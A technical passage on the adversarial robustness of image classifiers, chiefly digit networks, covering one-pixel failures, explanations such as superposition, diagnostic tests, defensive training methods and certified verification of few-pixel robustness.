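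The 64 lowest of a white pixel's 784 frequency components account for only 8% of its squared length, averaged over positions. Most of the change is therefore in higher frequencies, to which a digit network reacts weakly. This may be one reason why changing one pixel alters so few of the network's predictions.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the shortest distances to the decision boundary in directions where the classes differ, while Shamir and colleagues, in support of the dimpled manifold, found that the most damaging changes leave the image surface. These findings can both be true, although they seem to conflict. An autoencoder that compresses strongly will drop faint patterns even if they predict the label, so a direction can be informative and still count as off the surface.

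### Digits without their broad shapes

A table in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022), a doctoral thesis by one of the same researchers, shows how much networks depend on the information available to them. The table includes high-pass digits, from which the researchers removed the lowest quarter of the frequency components.

| Network and training images | Accuracy on plain digits | Accuracy on high-pass digits |
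|---|---|---|
| LeNet, plain | 99.35% | 44.09% |
| LeNet, high-pass | 96.35% | 98.65% |
| ResNet-18, plain | 99.53% | 15.73% |
| ResNet-18, high-pass | 88.38% | 98.71% |

Fine detail alone is enough to recognise nearly all the digits, yet the networks trained on plain digits do badly when given only fine detail. So a pattern can predict the label without the network relying on it. Explaining a failure by a predictive feature requires showing that the network that failed uses that feature.

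The high-pass networks also give some evidence about unfamiliar directions. Testing them on plain digits changes the image strongly in 196 directions that never varied during training. The LeNet loses only 2.3 percentage points, which would be surprising if it behaved erratically in those directions. However, nobody chose these changes to cause errors, and the training used momentum and weight decay, which by the earlier estimate for untouched weights would have left less than 0.1% of an unused starting weight. A network trained without weight decay might do much worse. The ResNet-18 lost ten points with the same training settings, so the design matters too.

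### Learned and built-in invariance

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) directly tested whether invariance comes from training in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*. For a single unit, they searched for images that all activate it strongly but differ from each other as much as possible. The unit is invariant to whatever differs between these images.

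They applied this to a layer of 256 units in a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet. While keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum, they could at least double the smallest difference between the images, and for some units increase it up to 100 times. All 256 units were more invariant than units in the same network with random weights, so the architecture alone doesn't produce this invariance.

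Architecture influences which invariances a network learns. Many VGG-19 units responded to a striped or gridded texture wherever its lines fell, but this was much less common in the corresponding layers of a ResNet-50 trained on the same task. Modas likewise notes that swapping the frequencies did not exactly mirror the distances, and points to later work showing that architectures favour certain directions.

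You could test this on digits by running the white-pixel sweep on a network before and after training. Comparing the number of flips would be misleading, because an untrained network has tiny margins. A fairer measure is how much a pixel changes the scores relative to how much the scores vary from one digit to another.

### Features that share the same units

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) gives a newer explanation based on how networks store features. It builds on the idea that a network can represent more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. If feature $i$ has direction $f_i$ and activation $a_i$, it also appears to activate feature $j$ by $a_i\,(f_i \cdot f_j)$. Normally few features are active at once, so these errors stay small. But an attacker can activate many features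 slightly. For example, fifty features with activations of 0.1 and overlaps of 0.2 add up to a false activation of 1.

They tested this with small networks that squeeze 100 input features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Networks that packed in more features per unit were more vulnerable, apart from a dip where features sat in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing. (The printed formula for features per unit divides by the number of inputs, but the results make sense only if one divides by the 20 units.)

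The evidence is weaker for ImageNet networks because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in them directly. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's internal values using a few active features at a time. These worked better on adversarially trained ResNet-18s, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. In a separate test, a strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

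The first result also fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, the network has fewer features to represent. Less superposition could then be a side effect of greater robustness. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that there may be several causes and that they can't measure how much superposition contributes.

### Tests you can run on a digit network

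The three main accounts lead to different expectations about a pixel that flips a digit when it turns white:

| Question | Arbitrary behaviour | Predictive feature | Boundary close to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the same pixel fail with other seeds? | Rarely | Often | Not necessarily |
| Does it fail in another architecture? | Rarely | Often | No clear prediction |
| Does the failure vanish without the starting weights? | Often | Rarely | No clear prediction |
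| Is that pixel brighter in the new class? | By chance | Usually | By chance |

One way to answer the question about seeds is to train about ten networks that differ only in their seed and compare the failing pixels of each digit. Some failing pixels will coincide by chance. If 20 pixels flip a digit in one network and 30 in another, two random sets of those sizes would have 20 × 30 / 784, or about 0.8, pixels in common on average. Failing pixels also form clusters, so a better baseline is the overlap after shifting one of the two maps at random. Finding that the same digits fail isn't enough, because a badly written digit has a small margin in every network.

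A large overlap is evidence against random starting weights as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that the pixel is a useful feature, because every convolutional network might mistake a dot for the end of a stroke. A small overlap is also ambiguous, since different seeds can lead networks to rely on different useful features.

One can test for transfer by giving the altered digits to another kind of network, such as a fully connected one if the first was convolutional. In a thesis, Modas ran this kind of test on three ImageNet networks, using a search that changes about 0.2% to 0.3% of the pixels. Changes made for one network fooled a different network 8% to 28% of the time. Modas concludes that the networks share some information but that most of the pattern is specific to each network.

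Even the transfer rates may overstate how often failures transfer. Random changes to a similar number of pixels flipped 13% to 18% of the pictures for these networks, and three of the six transfer rates were below the random rate for the receiving network. The comparison is rough because the random changes used only extreme colours, but it shows why you should also try other pixels of the same digit on the second network. If the original pixel does no better than those, the failure hasn't really transferred.

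The test with unused weights is easy to misread. If you set all the weights from a never-lit pixel to zero, a fully connected network can no longer react to that pixel at all, so the failure is bound to vanish. It is more informative to draw those weights again from their starting distribution several times. If different digits fail each time, the random values are responsible. (With the usual input scaling, black is −0.42. Before deleting a weight, add −0.42 times its value to the unit's bias, or the answers on ordinary digits will change too.)

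Pixels that vary slightly need a different approach. Save the first-layer starting weights $W_0$ and, after training without weight decay, compute

$$W' = W - W_0 P,$$

where $P$ keeps only the directions in which the training images hardly vary. This removes the random part and leaves what the network learned. If the failure disappears and clean accuracy stays the same, the starting weights were probably necessary for it. If accuracy drops, the result is hard to interpret, because training may have adjusted the other weights to fit the ones you removed.

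The training images are enough to answer the last question in the table. If the pixel is brighter on average in the new class than in the old one, that fits the features account. A pixel that is never lit in the training images has the same average in both classes, so it can't itself be a predictive feature, although a convolutional network may still apply something it learned elsewhere in the image. Pixels in the middle of the frame tend to have more influence anyway, so it helps to compare the failing pixel with those around it.

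This question may also matter for the straight-line images of Kügler and colleagues, where most of the damaging pixels were far from the line. Such a pixel may still be relevant, because it lies on a line at some other angle and, when lit in training, may be good evidence for the other class. Checking whether that angle belongs to the class the network switched to would settle this.

For photographs, Modas reports that the changed pixels often lay on animals' heads or resembled parts of the new class, such as the wings of a plane. This fits the features explanation, but the evidence comes from looking at examples. Average brightness is also an imperfect measure because it misses features that depend on several pixels together.

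The most direct test is to repeat the mislabelled training with digits. One-pixel changes cause too few misclassifications, but Modas made a LeNet misclassify 99.9% of the MNIST test digits by changing a median of about 13 pixels. You could alter each training digit this way until a network classifies it as the next digit, then train a new network on the altered digits with the new labels. If the new network classified well over 10% of clean digits correctly, the changed pixels would have to carry useful information. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the search might keep choosing the same few pixels for each class, and the new network would then learn to rely on that artificial pattern. You would also need to check before training that the altered digits haven't actually become the next digit, because the new labels would then be correct.

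## Making a classifier tolerate small changes and checking that it does

The cause of a failure determines which repair is worth trying. Clearing a pixel position can't help a network that mistakes a dot for the end of a stroke, and training on shifted digits won't fix a failure caused by a planted pixel.

| What the tests found | Repair to try first |
|---|---|
| Flips at never-lit pixels that differ from seed to seed | Clear those positions, or shrink their weights |
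| Flips at the same pixels for every seed, often near strokes | Add random white pixels in training, then few-pixel adversarial training |
| Wrong answers when the digit moves | Add shifted digits in training, or change the downsampling |
| Wrong answers when a planted pixel is missing | Remove the pixel from the training images, or place it at random |
| Flips at many pixels, but only on badly written digits | Add more digits of that kind |

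### Clearing empty positions and training on dirty digits

The simplest repair leaves the network unchanged and limits each input pixel to the largest brightness $M_i$ it reaches in the training images, replacing $x_i$ by $\min(x_i, M_i)$ before scaling. For the 67 never-lit pixels $M_i$ is 0, so a white dot there is removed before the first layer. Test accuracy hardly changes, because test digits almost never light up these positions. The rule also caps any value above the legal maximum. As related measures for a classifier of threes and sevens, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, suggest cropping the images more closely or cutting the connections to the border pixels.

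Clearing makes a network immune to changes at 8.5% of the positions, but those positions may include few of the vulnerable pixels. In Nam and Kil's sweeps of convolutional networks, the whole outermost ring held only 1.8% of the vulnerable pixels. Clearing also erases part of the digit if the digit lies off centre.

Adding random white pixels to the training images addresses more of the causes. If every training digit gets seven, each pixel that is never lit in the original images lights up about 540 times per pass through the 60,000 images, so training updates its weights. Training also exposes a convolutional network to isolated dots that aren't part of any stroke.

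Cavey, Dolan and Stock (2020), in *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, imitated three camera defects: "hot" pixels at full brightness, "dead" pixels at black, and "stuck" pixels at a random value. Their convolutional network classified 97.4% of clean digit images correctly. Changing two pixels at random positions lowered its accuracy by up to 19 percentage points, and five hot pixels lowered it by about 45. After training on digits with seven hot pixels each, the network was more than 97% accurate on digits with two changed pixels of any of the three kinds.

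The original network was unusually fragile. Trencseni's network lost only 0.7 points even under the worst white pixel for each digit. Cavey and colleagues scaled their data to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If they scaled each pixel separately, this would have greatly magnified rarely lit pixels, making the repair look more impressive than it would on an ordinary network.

On the photographs in CIFAR-10, the effect of training with defective pixels depended on the kind of defect. Training with stuck pixels helped against stuck, dead and hot pixels, but training with dead pixels lowered accuracy on images with hot pixels by up to four points. Cavey and colleagues also tried gradually increasing the share of altered images during training. This raised accuracy on digits with strong noise at every pixel from 19% to about 94%.

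All these tests used random positions. Suppose a digit has one vulnerable pixel. Seven random white pixels per pass have a 0.9% chance of including it, so over 50 passes there is only about a 36% chance that the network ever trains on that digit with that pixel lit. The network may still learn from similar digits and neighbouring pixels, but the training does not search for the worst case.

### Weight decay and adversarial training

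Adversarial training does look for the worst case, but only among the changes that the trainer allows. A linear classifier shows what can go wrong. Let its lead on an image be $y(w \cdot x + b)$, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for the two classes. If every pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst change lowers the lead by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| ,$$

while the worst change to a single pixel lowers it by at most $\max_i |w_i|$. Adversarial training against small changes to every pixel therefore penalises the sum of the weights and is indifferent to how they are distributed. A hundred weights of 0.1 and ten weights of 1 have the same sum, but one pixel can do ten times as much damage in the second case. The usual form of weight decay penalises the sum of the squares instead, which is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second, so it favours spreading the evidence over many pixels.

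Galloway and colleagues compared the two on threes and sevens, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.25. The figures for ordinary training come from an earlier study by Goodfellow and colleagues.

| Training | Error on clean digits | Error under the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 99% |
| With weight decay | 4% | 59% |
| Adversarial | about 4% | about 29% |

Adversarial training gave the best results in this table, but it left the classifier with only a few large weights. Setting about 20 pixels to white at the positions of those weights reduced its accuracy to chance or below. The ordinary classifier withstood this attack, and the one with weight decay was reasonably robust to both kinds of change.

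Their CIFAR-10 comparison is harder to interpret. A four-layer network trained with weight decay was 63.1% accurate after 26% of the colour values in each picture had been swapped at random, compared with 31.7% for a network trained adversarially against small changes to every pixel. The first network had only 0.4% as many weights, so weight decay may not explain the whole difference. A search that could choose which 1% of the values to change succeeded about equally often on the two networks, at 26.9% and 28.4%. When every pixel could change by up to about 40 grey levels, the adversarially trained network did better. Weight decay takes little computation and is worth using, but it doesn't defend against an attacker who chooses which pixels to change.

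### A digit network hardened against the wrong change

In 2018 the best-known robust MNIST network was one Madry and colleagues had trained against changes of up to 0.3 at every pixel. Schott and colleagues found that strongly changing a few pixels fooled this network more easily than an undefended one. Galloway and colleagues cite a similar result in which flipping five random pixels exposed the weakness.

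A network can gain this one-sided robustness by learning to threshold its input. Two ReLU units per pixel are enough:

$$T(x) = 2.5\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.7)\big].$$

This function outputs 0 for any brightness up to 0.3 and 1 for any brightness from 0.7 upwards, and it magnifies changes between those values by a factor of 2.5. On a digit made of pure black and white, it removes every change allowed in training, because black background that brightens to 0.3 stays black and a white stroke that fades to 0.7 stays white. But a black pixel that brightens to 0.7 or more comes out fully white.

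Thresholding explains why the training didn't protect the network against white pixels, but not why it made the network more vulnerable to them than an undefended network. The network may have become more vulnerable because it relied on fewer pixels, as the linear classifier did.

Schott and colleagues' own classifier avoids the problem in a different way. It has a separate model of each digit and searches the images that model can produce for the one closest to the input. Let $D_k$ be the squared distance from the input to the closest image for digit $k$. Changing one pixel between 0 and 1 changes the squared difference at that pixel by at most 1, whatever image the model produces. Each $D_k$ therefore changes by at most 1, and the gap between two digits changes by at most 2. If the right digit's distance is smaller than every other digit's by at least 21, an attacker has to change at least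 11 pixels to make the classifier choose a different digit.

An ordinary network has no such built-in limit on the effect of one pixel. The real classifier only approximates the guarantee, because its search can miss the closest image and its scores include another term. It still held up better than an ordinary network under Tramèr and colleagues' 25-pixel attack, though its labels matched people's less often on digits that had really changed class.

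### Adversarial training with a few pixels

The direct remedy is to train on the few-pixel changes themselves. For each batch of training images, the procedure is:

1. With the current weights, search for the set of pixels and colours that raises the loss most, within a limit on the number of pixels.
2. Put those pixels into the images and keep the true labels.
3. Take one step of gradient descent on the altered images.
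4. Search again on the next batch, because the weights have changed and other pixels may now be the most damaging.

The search in the first step usually uses Sparse-PGD, the gradient method described earlier, for 20 iterations. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) reports the best results when the pixel limit in training is six times the limit in the test, for example 120 pixels in training and 20 in the test.

Every search step requires running the network forwards and backwards, so taking 20 steps makes training slow. For small changes to every pixel, a single step is often enough. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried a single step for changes to a few pixels, and it failed. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 77.5% of clean photographs and 90.4% of those altered by the one-step search, but none under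 a strong combination of attacks that changed 20 pixels.

Oddly, the altered photographs were easier to classify than the clean ones. The search uses the true label to choose its pixels, so those pixels may have become a clue to the label, much like a planted pixel. Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the one-step search chose the right pixels but changed them by the wrong amount. Weakening the changes uncovered no widespread failures, and the strong attacks changed very different pixels. The one-step search was therefore choosing the wrong pixels, which is why established fixes that adjust the size of the changes didn't help.

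Even a good search leaves a second difficulty. When the weights change slightly, the worst small change to every pixel tends to shift only a little, but the most damaging pixel can jump from one side of the picture to the other. The next update then pushes the weights in an unrelated direction. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on how abruptly the gradient can change that grows with the distance between the old worst change and the new one. With the usual CIFAR-10 limits, this L2 distance can be up to 1 for changes of 0.5 in L2, about 3.5 for changes of 8/255 at every pixel, and about 27 for changes to any 120 pixels.

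They make training steadier in two ways. One is to mix the loss on clean and altered images,

$$(1-\alpha)\,L(x) + \alpha \max_{\delta} L(x+\delta),$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so that a jump in the second part matters less. The other is to replace the hard label, which puts all the probability on one class, with a softer one based on the network's own earlier or clean-image predictions. Soft labels mattered more. Mixing the losses alone left the one-step method at 2.6% accuracy under attack, while soft labels alone raised it to 29.3%.

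The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10. The attack can change any 20 of each image's 1,024 pixels. TRADES combines both ideas, and the methods in the last two rows add further soft labels and random noise.

| Training | Search steps | Time on one graphics card | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 20 | 5 h 16 min | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| TRADES | 20 | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 61.7% |
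| TRADES with additions | 20 | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 65.5% |
| One-step version with additions | 1 | 50 min | 82.5% | 63.0% |

Wu and colleagues' normally trained ResNet-18 was 94% accurate on clean photographs, about 12 points more than the most robust network. Plain TRADES looks like the better choice for most purposes, because it loses only about four points and is nearly as robust. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the 20-step methods took 325 to 360 hours and the one-step versions took 44 to 56.

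The accuracies under attack are upper limits, because the test uses a combination of Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS, and the newer search from 2026 often causes more misclassifications than that combination does.

### A vote among mostly hidden images

For a single pixel, testing all 256 grey levels is already a proof, because an ordinary image file allows no other values. Testing two pixels is much harder, because a digit image has 306,936 pairs of positions and there are 65,025 ways to change both pixels of a pair, for a total of about 20 billion altered images. At Nam and Kil's speed, checking one digit would take nearly three weeks. A guarantee for several pixels therefore needs a certificate that covers many altered images at once.

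Levine and Feizi's randomised ablation makes a classifier tolerate small changes by hiding most of the image. It keeps a small random set of pixels, replaces the rest with a special "missing" value, and runs the network on the result to get a digit. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the most frequent digit as the answer. The network has to be trained on such images, or it would do badly on them.

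Suppose each vote uses 45 of the 784 pixels. The chance that a random set misses one particular changed pixel is

$$\frac{784-45}{784} = 94.3\% .$$

A vote can change only if its set includes the changed pixel, so changing one pixel can affect at most 5.7% of the votes. A digit with more than 55.7% of the votes is certain to keep its majority. For $n$ changed pixels, the chance of missing them all is $\binom{784-n}{45} / \binom{784}{45}$:

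| Changed pixels | Random sets that miss them all | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 62.2% | 87.8% |
| 11 | 52.0% | 98.0% |
| 12 | 48.9% | impossible |

Keeping fewer pixels would extend the table, but it would give the network less of the digit to classify from. Levine and Feizi certified more than half of the MNIST images against any change of up to eight pixels.

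The argument doesn't depend on how the network works inside, so it applies to large networks too. But it certifies only the vote, not how the same network would react to a whole image. Since one can only sample the votes, the certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance. Deng, He and colleagues (2026) describe such methods in *FocusBranch* as giving strong certificates but needing significant running time.

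### Exact proofs for a few pixels

Exact verification proves a property of the network itself. The verifier replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. This gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the chosen digit's lead over another digit. If the function stays positive under every allowed change, none of those changes can switch the answer to that other digit.

Finding the lowest value of a linear function is easy. Suppose three pixels could lower it by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55. The total drop is 15.95 if all three can change, but 14.55 if only two can. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, prove that adding up the largest drops in this way gives the exact minimum, and extend the method to colour images. Its weakness is that straight lines fit a ReLU badly when the ReLU's input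 can vary a lot, and the linear function then drops below zero even when the network's answer is safe.

With four changed pixels, a digit image has 15.6 billion possible sets of positions, too many to check separately, so verifiers check larger blocks of pixels that each contain many sets. They choose the blocks using a covering design, a list of blocks such that every set of the size being checked lies inside at least one of them. For example, four pixels A, B, C and D form six pairs, but the three blocks ABC, ABD and BCD contain all of them. The verifier lets all the pixels in a block vary freely. If it can prove the block safe, every set inside it is safe too. If not, it splits the block with another covering design. When a block contains only as many pixels as the attacker may change, an exact solver either proves it safe or finds a change that makes the network misclassify the image.

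Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen presented the first verifier of this kind, Calzone, at the SPLASH conference in 2023. It usually took minutes per image, and a few hours for the hardest five-pixel cases. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced a faster successor, CoVerD. In one example, it used 292,561 blocks to prove a digit safe against any four changed pixels, which took about 23 minutes on eight graphics cards. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen then made CoVerD 1.2 to 7.1 times faster on its hardest cases by combining the blocks with their tighter bound.

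They also list exact one-pixel results for the first 100 test images of each dataset. In each of five MNIST networks, between one and five of the 94 to 99 correctly classified digits were vulnerable to a single-pixel change. In a small CIFAR-10 network, nine of 70 photographs were vulnerable. Without splitting, their bound could prove that 94 of the 97 safe digits were safe for a fully connected network, but it could prove none of the 94 for the largest convolutional network, so a failed proof is not evidence that a damaging change exists.

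Deng and colleagues added another way to divide the problem. Their verifier can fix the position of one changed pixel and let the others lie anywhere, which gives 784 cases for a digit. It fixes a second pixel only if it can't prove a case. It first tests a sample of cases to estimate whether this method or a covering design will be quicker. The table shows their results for two MNIST networks, with up to 30 minutes per digit on a machine with four graphics cards. The convolutional network classified 94 of 100 digits correctly, and the fully connected one classified 99 correctly.

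| Network and changed pixels | Damaging change known | Proved safe | Undecided | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 3 | 10 | 84 | 0 | 9 s |
| Convolutional, 4 | 20 | 74 | 0 | 20 s |
| Convolutional, 5 | 27 | 67 | 0 | 49 s |
| Convolutional, 6 | 32 | 55 | 7 | 131 s |
| Fully connected, 3 | 8 | 91 | 0 | 5 s |
| Fully connected, 4 | 17 | 81 | 1 | 82 s |
| Fully connected, 5 | 31 | 47 | 21 | 192 s |
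| Fully connected, 6 | 40 | 13 | 46 | 401 s |

Across all the networks tested with five pixels, the new verifier proved 641 of 740 cases, compared with 375 for the best earlier one. These counts exclude every image with a known damaging change, so they measure the verifier's performance, not the networks' robustness.

Deng and colleagues also retrained the fully connected network to resist changes to a few pixels. For five-pixel changes, the number of digits proved safe rose from 47 to 61, but the number with a known damaging change fell only from 31 to 30. At least on these digits, the training mainly made safety easier to prove.

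Network size is still the main limit. On an MNIST network with 34,688 units, the verifier proved for eight of the ten digits tried that changing three pixels could not alter the classification, and each proof took 13 minutes on average. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it proved the same for four of the five photographs that had no known damaging three-pixel change.

### An order for the checks

It makes sense to run the cheap checks first and to start again from the top after every repair, because a repair can undo an earlier one. Each check catches a failure that the others can miss:

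1. **Clean accuracy.** Run all 10,000 test digits. This catches a repair that has damaged ordinary recognition.
2. **Full sweep.** Change every pixel of every correctly classified digit, first to white and black and then to the greys. This catches single damaging pixels, and the position map shows whether a repair has removed them or only cleared the rim. Repeat it for several seeds, since one network may have been lucky.
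3. **Worst-case search.** Allow several pixels, and use both a gradient search and a random one. This catches damaging combinations, as well as networks that resist only the search used in their training.
4. **Certificate.** Try to prove about 100 digits safe for a stated number of pixels. This catches changes that every search has missed. Report undecided digits separately from vulnerable ones.
5. **Unseen corruptions.** Use shifts, fog, blur and the other changes in *MNIST-C*, keeping some of them out of training. This catches a repair that works only for the change it was trained on, or that makes other changes more harmful, as thresholding can.
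6. **Images whose true class has changed.** Have people label digits that someone has altered into other digits, and compare the network's answers before and after the repair. This catches excessive invariance. If agreement with people has fallen, some of the new stability comes from ignoring strokes that distinguish one digit from another.
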